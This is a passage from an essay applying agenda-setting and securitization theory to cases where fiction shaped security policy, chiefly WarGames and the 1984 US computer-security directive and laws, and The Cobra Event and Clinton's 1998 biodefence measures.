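# How Fiction and Security Rhetoric Shape the AI Risk Policy Agenda

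## Two theories: how issues reach the agenda and how they become security threats

Governments sometimes adopt rules on a danger soon after a film, novel, forecast or public warning draws attention to it. For example, the film *WarGames* (1983) preceded the first US rules on computer security. Some researchers and company executives now warn that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. One such warning reached the US Congress in September 2026.

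A law that follows a frightening story did not necessarily result from it. Someone first has to take up the danger as a problem for government, and people with authority have to agree on a remedy. Two bodies of research help explain this process. Political scientists who study agenda-setting examine how an issue gains serious attention from officials, and their work is mainly useful for explaining when a government acts. International relations scholars who study securitization examine how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Their research is mainly useful for explaining what kind of action a government can justify.

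### The media, public and policy agendas

In this research, an agenda is a ranking of issues by attention. The media agenda consists of the issues that news organisations cover most prominently, and the public agenda consists of the issues that people tell pollsters are most important. The policy agenda consists of the issues that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. It is always short because, as Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, governments face far more problems than they have the attention and money to deal with.

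Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw were the first to study the link between the media and public agendas empirically, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the news media's priorities became the public's. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviewed the scores of similar studies that followed. Their results were mixed, but on the whole they showed a positive correlation between the two agendas, and often a causal link, especially for issues that do not affect most people directly, such as foreign policy. Few people have experienced a cyberattack on a power grid or a dangerous AI system, so the same should be true of these issues.

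Coverage also affects how people understand an issue. Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem and remedy stand out. Weaver and colleagues describe a case from Texas, where the share of people naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Over two and a half years, public concern correlated at 0.70 with newspapers' crime coverage and at 0.78 with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person. The gap between the two correlations is small, and trends can rise together for many reasons. But the falling crime rate rules out the simplest alternative, that Texans were reacting to more crime.

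More coverage of an issue does not always make people more concerned about it. During the 1990 German election, readers of the tabloid *Bild* came to consider the problems of the former East Germany less important, although the paper was printing more about them. The researchers attributed this to the tone of the coverage, since almost all the early stories were optimistic.

The media agenda's effect on the policy agenda is less certain. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of this effect. Almost half found that news coverage strongly affected politicians, and seven found a weak effect or hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what the studies measured. Those that found strong effects had measured symbolic acts, such as presidential speeches and press briefings, while those that measured legislation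 and spending found much weaker effects. A film mentioned in a president's speech has therefore reached the symbolic agenda, but showing that it influenced a law or budget requires separate evidence.

Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that attention to AI in the US Congress followed public attention to it on social media. This happened when the public was discussing AI's economic side, but not when it was discussing ethics.

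### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues reach the policy agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and opportunities to decide arise separately and combine in unpredictable ways. This means people may propose a solution before the problem it is eventually used to address has arisen.

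In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the framework that Kingdon built on this idea. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and proposals from people inside and outside government. The politics stream contains elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from interest groups. These streams mostly run separately. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide for a short period, called a policy window, in which change is possible. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who promote a problem or proposal, wait for a window and then try to convince officials that their preferred solution answers the current problem.

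Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to design a remedy from scratch, so proposals that already exist have the best chance of being adopted.

A focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws attention to a problem, can help to open a window. Accidents and disasters are the usual examples, but a film with a very large audience might have a similar effect. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events do not open windows automatically. Their effect depends on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Signé also describes "problem brokers", Åsa Knaggård's term for people who use knowledge, values and emotions to present something as a public problem without proposing what to do about it. Many novelists and film-makers fit this description. If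 they succeed in getting a problem recognised, the remedy comes from other people who already have a proposal.

Reaching the agenda also does not guarantee a law. Later researchers separated the agenda window, in which a proposal emerges, from the decision window, in which vetoes and party bargaining determine whether it passes. A story may help open the agenda window without affecting the votes.

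The framework fits too easily, and this weakness matters for the cases that follow. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted its users for failing to define and measure the main concepts consistently. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political will that came before it. The three streams are a good guide to where to look for evidence, but finding all three does not establish that any particular story or event was a cause of the law.

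### Long stability and sudden change

Policy in most areas hardly changes from one year to the next, and Kingdon's framework does not readily explain why. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated-equilibrium theory to explain long periods of stability and occasional bursts of change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the limits of attention. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time, so the government leaves thousands of others to small communities of specialists, who make modest adjustments out of public view. Major changes tend to occur when an issue moves from the specialists to Congress and the president.

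Sometimes a single interest dominates the specialist community, a situation Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. It rests on an institution responsible for the issue and a simple, favourable image of the policy. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had both. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) reports that in 1955 Americans were convinced that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. Such images mix facts with emotional appeals, and this is one point at which fiction could plausibly enter the process.

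Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare the stable periods to a thermostat, because pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other. Bursts of change are more like a bandwagon. Political leaders sense that the public is worried and talk about the issue, which worries the public more, and the cycle continues for a while.

US crime policy went through such a burst in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings rose together, during a period of riots in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say whether the coverage, the concern or the hearings were the primary cause. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a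 film caused a law passed during a similar burst.

Baumgartner and Jones also argue that it matters which institution handles an issue. Courts, legislatures, regulators and state governments have different rules and participants, and a policy entrepreneur who fails in one can try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. For example, the settlement that cost the US tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars came mostly from legal theories that the attorney general of Mississippi had promoted. Institutions that gain authority over an issue during a burst tend to keep it after public attention has faded. A story that helps move an issue from a civilian regulator to a security agency could therefore affect policy long after people have forgotten it.

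### Securitization

Putting an issue on the agenda does not settle how far a government may go in addressing it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, took up that question in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The Copenhagen School examined how a community comes to regard something as a threat, whereas the dominant approaches in security studies had treated threats as objective facts and force as the natural response. The school held that issues in any area of life can come to be seen as threats, including migration, disease and the environment.

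The process starts when a speaker, such as a president or a minister, presents something as a threat to survival and asks for urgent measures. This is called a securitizing move. The referent object is what the speaker says is threatened, such as a state or humanity. The audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, such as voters, legislators or a president. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify extraordinary measures, which are steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or outright bans.

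*‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, quotes the Copenhagen School's condition that securitization occurs "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A minister whose warning parliament ignores has made a securitizing move, but the move has failed. Success does not require the government to carry out the extraordinary measures, only that the claim gain the support needed to justify them.

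A securitizing move can concern a real threat or an imaginary one. George W. Bush made such a move when he persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, which he did not. A speaker who warned of a real epidemic in the same terms would also be making one. Describing warnings about AI as securitizing moves therefore does not dismiss them.

The audience is the least developed part of the theory, and Wæver has agreed that the term needs a better definition. The Copenhagen School gave no clear way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim that something is a threat. One scholar proposed treating a change in policy as evidence of acceptance, but that is circular if the question is whether a warning changed policy. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win public support for invading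 Iraq but obtained Parliament's agreement, and the invasion went ahead. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses the term "enabling audience" for the body whose consent empowers a government to act. Léonard and Kaunert have suggested using Kingdon's streams to distinguish the audiences and trace how they affect one another, which is the most direct link between the two theories.

Thierry Balzacq objects more generally that context and practice matter as well as words. The Copenhagen School borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. On this view, the word "security" has a power of its own. Balzacq argues that securitization depends on a speaker using metaphors, analogies, images, emotions and policy tools in a particular context, so that an audience comes to see something as critically vulnerable. On his account, a film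 can contribute without containing a demand for emergency powers, because it supplies an image that a later speaker can use.

The objection seems right, since a warning that persuades legislators a week after a blackout might have bored them a year earlier. But Balzacq's definition does not require the response to be exceptional, and it covers so many practices that most urgent policies would count as securitization. The Copenhagen definition is better for deciding whether securitization has occurred, though Balzacq's work is more helpful for explaining why a move succeeded or failed.

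### Threats to humanity and risks to manage

Most securitizing moves concern a state or a nation. Copenhagen scholars had argued that this level would be the most active, partly because speakers struggle to find an audience for threats to anything larger. Buzan and Wæver reconsidered that view in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) and examined securitization above the level of states, which they called macrosecuritization. For AI, the referent object is humanity as a whole. Finding an audience is still difficult because no parliament represents all of humanity, so a speaker who warns of human extinction still has to persuade national governments.

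Olaf Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, offers an alternative to both. Corry distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. A government can try to defeat or exclude an enemy, but such conditions call for long-term precaution, so risk-based framing presents a danger as something to manage continuously through rules and safety margins. Some writers have argued that talk of risk merely widens securitization by making exceptional measures permanent and applying them to hypothetical dangers. Corry replies that talk of risk follows a different logic, but the writers' worry remains reasonable in some cases because a government can also defend permanent surveillance as a precaution.

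The three framings differ in what they license:

| Framing | Referent object | How the speaker presents the danger | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization at the level of the state | A nation or state | An enemy or hostile act that threatens its survival | Secrecy, emergency powers and bans directed at the source of the threat |
| Macrosecuritization | Humanity | A danger to everyone, which no state can remove alone | Exceptional limits that bind many states, including rivals |
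| Risk-based framing | Anything of value, at any scale | Conditions under which harm could occur | Permanent rules, inspections and safety margins |

These are tendencies, and security language does not determine the policy response. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a 2012 article on climate politics, Methmann and Rothe observe that speakers often describe climate change as a crisis or even an apocalypse, yet this has rarely led to extraordinary measures. It has usually led to piecemeal, technical policy typical of risk management. People can also stop describing an issue as a matter of survival and return it to ordinary political bargaining, which scholars call desecuritization.

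### One warning through both theories

Suppose a minister tells parliament that telephone equipment from a foreign manufacturer could shut down the country's power grid. For years, a telecommunications regulator and a few network operators have chosen equipment on price and reliability, and nobody else has taken much interest. Three years ago, a civil servant proposed security checks on suppliers, but nothing came of it. Then a television drama about a national blackout draws a large audience, and a month later a neighbouring country has a real blackout.

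In Kingdon's terms, the real blackout is a focusing event, and the drama may have prepared people to see it as a problem of foreign equipment. The civil servant's proposal was already in the policy stream. If an election is near and the minister wants to appear decisive, a policy window opens. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the image of the equipment has changed from cheap and reliable to dangerous, and the issue has moved from the regulator to parliament. If parliament gives the issue to the intelligence service, that service will probably keep it.

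In the Copenhagen School's terms, the minister is the speaker, the nation is the referent object, the manufacturer or the government behind it is the threat, and parliament is the enabling audience. The securitizing move succeeds if parliament lets the minister ban the equipment immediately, on secret evidence and with no right of appeal. If parliament instead debates the matter and passes the civil servant's checks through the normal procedure, the issue has reached the agenda and produced a law without securitization. Balzacq would add that the recent blackout, the minister's reputation and the pictures from the drama all affected how the speech came across.

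The same television drama could also have led the minister to describe the danger differently. A claim that failures of connected grids could destroy civilisation would be an attempt at macrosecuritization, and would suggest an international agreement as the response. A risk-based speech would start from the fact that any equipment can fail or contain a flaw, whoever made it, and would support regular audits, several suppliers and manual controls for the grid.

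### Four questions for judging influence

Whether the drama affected the minister or parliament is a separate question. Sevenans, in *One concept, many interpretations*, examines the same problem in research on news coverage and politics. Political action often follows coverage, but politicians and journalists may both be reacting to the same outside information, and many news stories originate with politicians. Sevenans distinguishes cases in which coverage was necessary for a political initiative, cases in which it only made action easier, and cases in which it had no effect. Four questions help to make the same distinction for films, novels and warnings.

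1. Did the decision maker see it and say so? A diary entry or the minutes of a meeting are good evidence, and a remark in a memoir decades later is weaker. A statement of this kind is not conclusive either. Politicians use the media strategically, and a popular film can be a convenient way to explain a decision that they had already made for other reasons.

2. Was the policy already under way? Earlier drafts, hearings and budget requests can answer this. On Kingdon's account an earlier proposal will usually exist, so finding one does not exclude influence. It does mean that the story affected the timing or the support, and not the origin of the idea. It is also worth checking whether officials helped to produce the story, since they may have been promoting a plan of their own.

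3. Does the policy address what the story showed? If the drama was about a hidden switch in foreign equipment and parliament then paid for storm-proof power lines, the connection is weak. A close match counts for more, especially on a detail that officials had not considered before.

4. What else happened at the time? Accidents, elections, wars and scandals can produce both a receptive audience and a new law. In the invented case, the neighbouring country's blackout might have been enough without the drama. The most useful comparison would be with a third country that had the same kind of equipment and heard the same news of the blackout, but where nobody had seen the drama.

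## WarGames and the first US rules on computer security

*WarGames* opened in US cinemas on 3 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the main computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fifteen months later, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first presidential directive on computer security. Congress passed its first computer crime law the following month. Popular accounts often credit the film with both. The surviving records support part of that claim, mostly the part about Reagan's directive.

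### Reagan's question

The best account of the directive's origin is the journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), which draws on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. On Wednesday 8 June he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear weapons and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He interrupted to ask who had seen the film, and when nobody had, he described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

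According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The process took 15 months, and officials spent much of that time arguing about how much power to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Some later versions shorten this considerably. In *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, the White House "quickly drafted" the directive after Vessey's answer.

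### What was ready before the film

Vessey could answer within a week because other people had already studied the problem. His staff sent Reagan's question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who was the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA and had once worked at the agency. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Latham was sure of the answer because he knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed those countries could eventually do the same to the United States.

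MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the US military's concern with computer security to the 1960s, when time-sharing systems first let many people use one machine. In April 1967 Willis Ware, the head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank, presented a paper on the risks. He argued that once people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move from unclassified files to secret ones. The military was about to launch ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. ARPANET's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, asked his superiors not to burden the project with a security requirement, arguing that building the network was hard enough and that the Soviets were decades behind.

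In the late 1970s, NSA technicians discovered that President Jimmy Carter's supposedly secure telephone calls travelled partly by microwave, which Soviet listening posts could intercept. Towards the end of Carter's presidency, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, set up a Computer Security Center to test equipment for the whole Defense Department, on orders from the Pentagon office that Latham later took over. Some NSA managers had little enthusiasm for this work because foreign governments used much of the same hardware and software, and fixing its flaws would make the agency's own spying harder.

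The film also drew on Ware's expertise. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing the screenplay in 1980 when a hacker friend told them about software that dialled every telephone number in an area code and recorded which ones a modem answered. They wanted their hero to find NORAD this way but doubted that a military computer would accept calls from public lines. Lasker lived near RAND and called its public affairs office, which sent them to Ware. Ware had helped design NORAD's software, and he told them that the computer was supposed to be closed but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

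Ware also sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. Latham's answer was therefore not an independent check on the film, since the plot and the answer both came partly from the same small group of specialists. However, Kaplan gives no sign that the group planted the story to promote a policy. The screenwriters made the first call, looking for a believable plot.

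### From a telephone directive to a computer directive

An early draft of NSDD-145 survives in the agency's files as the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September 1983. The note concerns revising Presidential Directive 24 (PD-24), which Carter had issued in November 1977 to protect telecommunications. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group from several departments to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August, and its members received a draft from the NSA.

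These dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group met less than three months after Reagan's question. The note does not mention *WarGames*, but that proves little, because a CIA official writing a routine note to another had no need to explain what had interested the president. The papers do show that the directive grew out of an existing policy and that the agency with the most to gain wrote the first draft.

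The main addition was computers, which PD-24 had not specifically covered. The CIA official who wrote the note said this significantly changed the directive's scope. If the film affected the content of NSDD-145, it was most likely here. But there was also a technical reason for the change. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), states that the traditional distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was disappearing. The NSA already had a computer security centre and would probably have wanted computers included anyway.

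NSDD-145 made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The director could review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipment for that purpose. Agencies had to secure any system that handled classified information and to protect unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. A new committee would write the detailed policies. Latham, who drafted the directive, made the holder of his own post the committee's chairman, and NSA staff would serve as its permanent secretariat.

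The directive allowed the government only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. The National Manager also could not examine another department's facilities without the consent of that department's head. Kaplan's *Dark Territory* therefore overstates the directive's reach when it says that Latham's wording would have placed every computer in America, including business and personal machines, under the NSA's watch. The NSA's new role in civilian parts of the government was still a large change from PD-24.

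NSDD-145 was also not the first federal rule on computer security. The Office of Management and Budget had issued security requirements for agencies' computers in 1978, and one paragraph of NSDD-145 required the office to bring them into line with the new policy. Enforcement had been weak. In April 1984 a House subcommittee criticised the office for failing to carry out reviews that its own procedures required.

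### The 414s and the hearings in Congress

Congress had also taken up computer security before the film. In February 1983 its research service completed a 241-page overview of the subject by Louise Becker, who later helped prepare hearings on it. A House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, held the hearings on three days in September and October 1983. By then there was a real case to discuss. The 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers who named themselves after the local area code, had broken into computers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York.

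The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials played a short clip from *WarGames* to show how easily an outsider could get into a computer. Its first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. Ware testified at a later session. The report that followed, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), mentions the film as an illustration of a new hacker culture and again in a passage on stolen passwords.

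The real intrusions required less ingenuity than the one in the film. The hackers got into the Los Alamos computer with a password that was printed in the manufacturer's manual and that nobody at the laboratory had changed. They created an account called "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*. A congressman asked Patrick at what point he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, and Patrick replied that it was when the FBI knocked at his door.

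The account name shows that the group knew the film, but the film did not turn them into hackers. *WarGames When Hacking Went Mainstream* points out that the 414s had been breaking into computers well before the film came out, although news reports described them as imitators.

The subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, not from the outside hackers the media focused on. Ware made the same point using a database of about 1,100 computer crimes that Donn Parker had compiled at the research institute SRI International. In most of them, the culprit was an authorised user who knew the system well enough to profit from it. The subcommittee asked for a national commission, better training and national policies to protect critical systems.

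The subcommittee made these recommendations five months before Reagan signed NSDD-145. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step and judged it broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations for sensitive information. Reagan's question may have started the work on the directive, but by the time he signed it, members of Congress were asking for something similar for their own reasons.

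### A crime bill that had waited since 1977

The criminal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, came from the House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, under William Hughes of New Jersey. Glickman's subcommittee, which showed the *WarGames* clip, belonged to the House science committee. *New Book Casts Cultural Spotlight on History of Internet*, a University of Arkansas press release on Stephanie Ricker Schulte's book about the internet and popular culture, gives a common version of events that leaves out this difference, in which a congressional committee screened the film and the Act followed. The Judiciary Committee's July 1984 report on the bill did cite *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do by automatic dialling.

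Congress had been considering computer crime for years. *Computer Crime* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986) traces this interest to several large frauds in the early 1970s and to a 1976 audit that found 69 computer-related crimes in federal programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill in 1977 and a modified version in the next Congress. Neither passed, chiefly because members feared extending federal jurisdiction too far. Bill Nelson, who had helped pass a computer crime law in Florida in 1978, brought a version of Ribicoff's bill to the US House in 1981.

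Interest in computer crime legislation rose sharply after the summer of 1983. *Attacks on computers* (1984), a summary from Los Alamos, counts six computer crime bills introduced in the House that year. The Office of Technology Assessment found at least ten measures over the full two-year Congress, and attributed the eventual decision to act partly to publicity about hackers. Congress passed Hughes's bill in its last hours in October 1984, as part of a large spending measure. The law made it a felony to obtain classified information by entering a computer without authority, and a misdemeanour to obtain information held by financial institutions or the federal government in the same way.

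House and Senate negotiators removed two sections that would have covered break-ins affecting interstate commerce, so the law did little for most private companies. The objection that had stopped Ribicoff's bill was probably still strong. Two years later, Congress expanded the law with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It added offences for computer fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords, and covered some crimes that involved computers in more than one state. The act, as amended, is still the main federal law against hacking.

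### How the hacker became a teenager

The film probably had more influence on how legislators pictured the problem than on whether they acted. Few Americans had used a computer network in 1983. Schulte, quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *meryl alper on citations and elision* (2016), notes that many people had bought home computers but few had modems. Most therefore learned about networks from films and news before using one. Agenda-setting research suggests that coverage influences people's priorities most when they lack direct experience of an issue.

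Schulte found that every major US news organisation asked government and military officials whether the plot of WarGames could happen, and she calls the reaction a "media panic", according to electronic book review. In her account, participants in the debate portrayed both the technology and its users as rebellious teenagers who needed parental control. Policymakers could then describe regulation as parental guidance, which sounded less threatening than state control of a new medium, and the law they adopted was fairly lenient.

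Schulte's reading has support in Glickman's hearings, where witnesses compared hacking to joyriding in a stolen car and Representative Ron Wyden suggested teaching ethics in basic computer courses. Parker complained that the media treated hackers as "Robin Hoods of the Information Age". The 1984 law's misdemeanour penalties also fit the reading. The felony for taking classified information fits less well, because it treated the intruder more like a spy than a wayward child.

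The structure of the law is better evidence of the image's influence. Ribicoff's bill had listed fraud, theft, altering records and using computers without authorisation. Hughes built the new law around trespass, meaning unauthorised access to particular kinds of information, which both the film's hero and the 414s had committed. Yet experts had told Congress that dishonest employees did more damage, and the Office of Technology Assessment later wrote that there was "no question" that the significance of teenage hackers had been overblown. Hughes may have had other reasons for choosing trespass, such as keeping federal jurisdiction narrow, so the influence is plausible but unproven.

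Scholars disagree about the image the film gave hackers. *WarGames and the Refamiliarization of the Hacker* reports that some critics find the film troubling and countercultural, while others consider it light-hearted and conservative. Its effect on policy is also unsettled. In a mailing-list discussion that Alper (2016) began with *Please Read the Article*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay observed that Schulte does not make clear whether the film led policymakers to do something they would not otherwise have done. It may only have given them a convenient way to talk about security problems that were already emerging. Lindsay also found Kaplan's causal argument ambiguous, because Ware had influenced both the film and earlier policy.

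### The backlash against the NSA

Opposition to the NSA's new role began inside the government. Comparing PD-24 with the proposed directive, the CIA noted that the NSA's director had been one of ten equal members of the old committee and would now have a predominant role. It wanted the title of National Manager removed, and doubted that the NSA had shown any expertise in computers. The draft directive also provided for government strategies to protect private systems, and in February 1984 the CIA said it thought the attorney general should examine whether a military agency could legally pursue that goal. In April the CIA complained that the draft left open what would happen once attention shifted from telecommunications to computers.

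The CIA objected partly because it did not want the NSA inspecting its systems or reviewing its budget. But it also had a legal concern, similar to the one members of Congress later raised. The final directive kept the National Manager but softened the 1983 draft's wording on private companies.

In October 1986 the administration went further when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which built on NSDD-145 and applied to computers and telecommunications across the federal government. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and prominent defender of civil liberties, objected to giving such a role to an agency that Congress and presidents had confined to foreign surveillance. Glickman, whose subcommittee had held the 1983 hearings, introduced the bill that became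 the Computer Security Act of 1987, and Brooks steered it through the House as chairman of the Government Operations Committee. The House passed it on 22 June 1987 and the Senate on 21 December, according to a note by Ware in a paper for RAND. Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

The act gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, responsibility for security standards for most unclassified federal computers. The NSA could advise the bureau but no longer had the final say, though it kept its authority over classified and military systems. Ware, who had advised both the screenwriters and the NSA, had recommended a larger role for the bureau in his paper. NSDD-145 was replaced in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992). The division between civilian and national security systems was still in place after a further reform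 in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Computer Security*).

The episode partly resembles securitization. Reagan's staff described insecure computers as part of a "hostile intelligence threat" and gave the secretive NSA powers over civilian departments, but they did not claim that the nation's survival was at stake. Reagan could sign a directive without a vote in Congress, so Latham needed to persuade only the president and his advisers. Congress was a second audience, and it did not accept that the threat justified the NSA's role. The 1987 act returned most civilian systems to ordinary administration and left national security systems with the NSA.

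### What the film changed

The evidence that the decision maker saw the story is stronger here than in most such cases. Reagan described the film in front of more than 16 people and asked a specific question about it before he received any advice on the matter, so he does not seem to have used the film to justify a decision he had already made. The main weakness is that Kaplan reconstructed the scene decades later, partly from participants' memories.

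Much of the policy was ready before Reagan asked. The NSA had the expertise, an existing directive (PD-24) to rewrite and a well-placed ally in Latham, who used the president's interest to promote the policy. The film may have prompted the rewrite, since the working group first met after Reagan's question. But by September 1983 the White House had already issued a separate directive on telecommunications, NSDD-97, and officials might soon have rewritten PD-24 anyway. *WarGames* probably hastened NSDD-145 and gave it presidential backing. There is no evidence that the film inspired the decision to put the NSA in charge, which was Latham's.

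The directive matches the film only loosely. Both concern intruders who reach government computers through telecommunications lines, and under the directive officials were to start with computers connected to such networks. But the intruders in NSDD-145 are foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals, with no mention of teenagers. Neither the directive nor the computer crime laws dealt with the film's central warning, which was about letting a computer control nuclear missiles.

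Other events make the film's effect on Congress harder to isolate. The 414s gave Congress a real crime and a young witness within months of the film's release, and computers were spreading quickly through government and business. Florida had passed its computer crime law in 1978, before the film or the 414s, and by early 1986, 45 states had some kind of computer crime law. Congress would probably have passed a federal law without WarGames, though perhaps later and with less attention to the outsider at a home computer.

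## Presidents and ministers who cited fiction: biological weapons, vaccines and AI

In at least three later cases, a leader or a close aide named a work of fiction when explaining a policy. President Bill Clinton read a novel about an engineered virus shortly before he expanded US defences against biological weapons in 1998. The British health secretary Matt Hancock said in 2021 that the film *Contagion* had influenced how much Covid vaccine he wanted to buy. On the day in 2023 that President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, a White House aide mentioned a *Mission: Impossible* film while describing Biden's interest in the technology. The evidence that fiction influenced policy is much stronger in some of these cases than in others, although journalists described all three in similar terms.

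### The Cobra Event and Clinton's biodefence programme

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997, a deranged scientist releases a virus in New York City that combines features of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus. Its victims gnaw off their own lips and fingers. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) gives the fullest history of the policy that followed, using government documents and interviews with nine participants. Wright criticizes that policy, but most of the facts below come from participants who supported it.

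Clinton writes in his memoirs, which Wright quotes, that he heard of Preston's novel at a private gathering in late December 1997. He asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could re-engineer a virus or combine smallpox with another one. Venter said they could, and urged him to read the novel. So Clinton was already worried about nearly the same threat as the novel's before he read it, although the plot may have influenced how he remembered his question. After reading it, he asked senior officials and members of Congress to read it and tell him what they thought. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

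In March 1998 Richard Clarke, who worked on counterterrorism in the White House, ran a secret exercise for about 40 senior officials in which a different invented virus spread through California and the Southwest. Clarke wanted the departments to take biological terrorism seriously, and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had told him to frighten the Cabinet into it. On 10 April, Clinton met seven outside experts in front of his Cabinet and asked whether fears like those in the novel were plausible. They said yes, and afterwards proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million on a stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

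On 22 May Clinton announced three directives, on counterterrorism, the protection of information networks and the continuity of government. One of them made Clarke the national coordinator. In June Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, and Congress approved most of it. The health department's budget for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in the 1998 fiscal year to $173.1 million in 1999. The 1999 budget included $51 million for the first national stockpile of medicines for civilians.

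Much of this had causes older than the novel. In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. Investigators learned that the cult had also tried to use anthrax. Congress responded in 1996 by authorising $42.6 million to prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, partly by training local emergency workers. Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme in 1995. In February 1998 Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run the Soviet programme, described it on American television.

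The proposals for medicines and research also already had an advocate. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, had been calling for a large civilian research programme since 1995. He had edited a special issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on biological weapons, published two months before the novel, and he gave Clinton a copy of the issue at the April meeting. In Kingdon's terms, Lederberg was a policy entrepreneur with a solution ready, and the president's alarm opened a policy window for him.

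Officials and former officials had also helped produce the story. Richard Danzig, who was under secretary of the Navy until 1997, introduced Preston to people in the government and suggested changes to the book. Preston also took advice from Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the United States before it gave them up, and from Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service. Young later helped Clarke choose the experts for the April meeting, and the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) records that he moderated it. When Clinton asked whether the novel was plausible, the moderator was someone who had advised Preston. The same problem arose with *WarGames*, but its screenwriters had approached the expert in search of a plot, while Danzig and Young were already campaigning for better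 biodefence.

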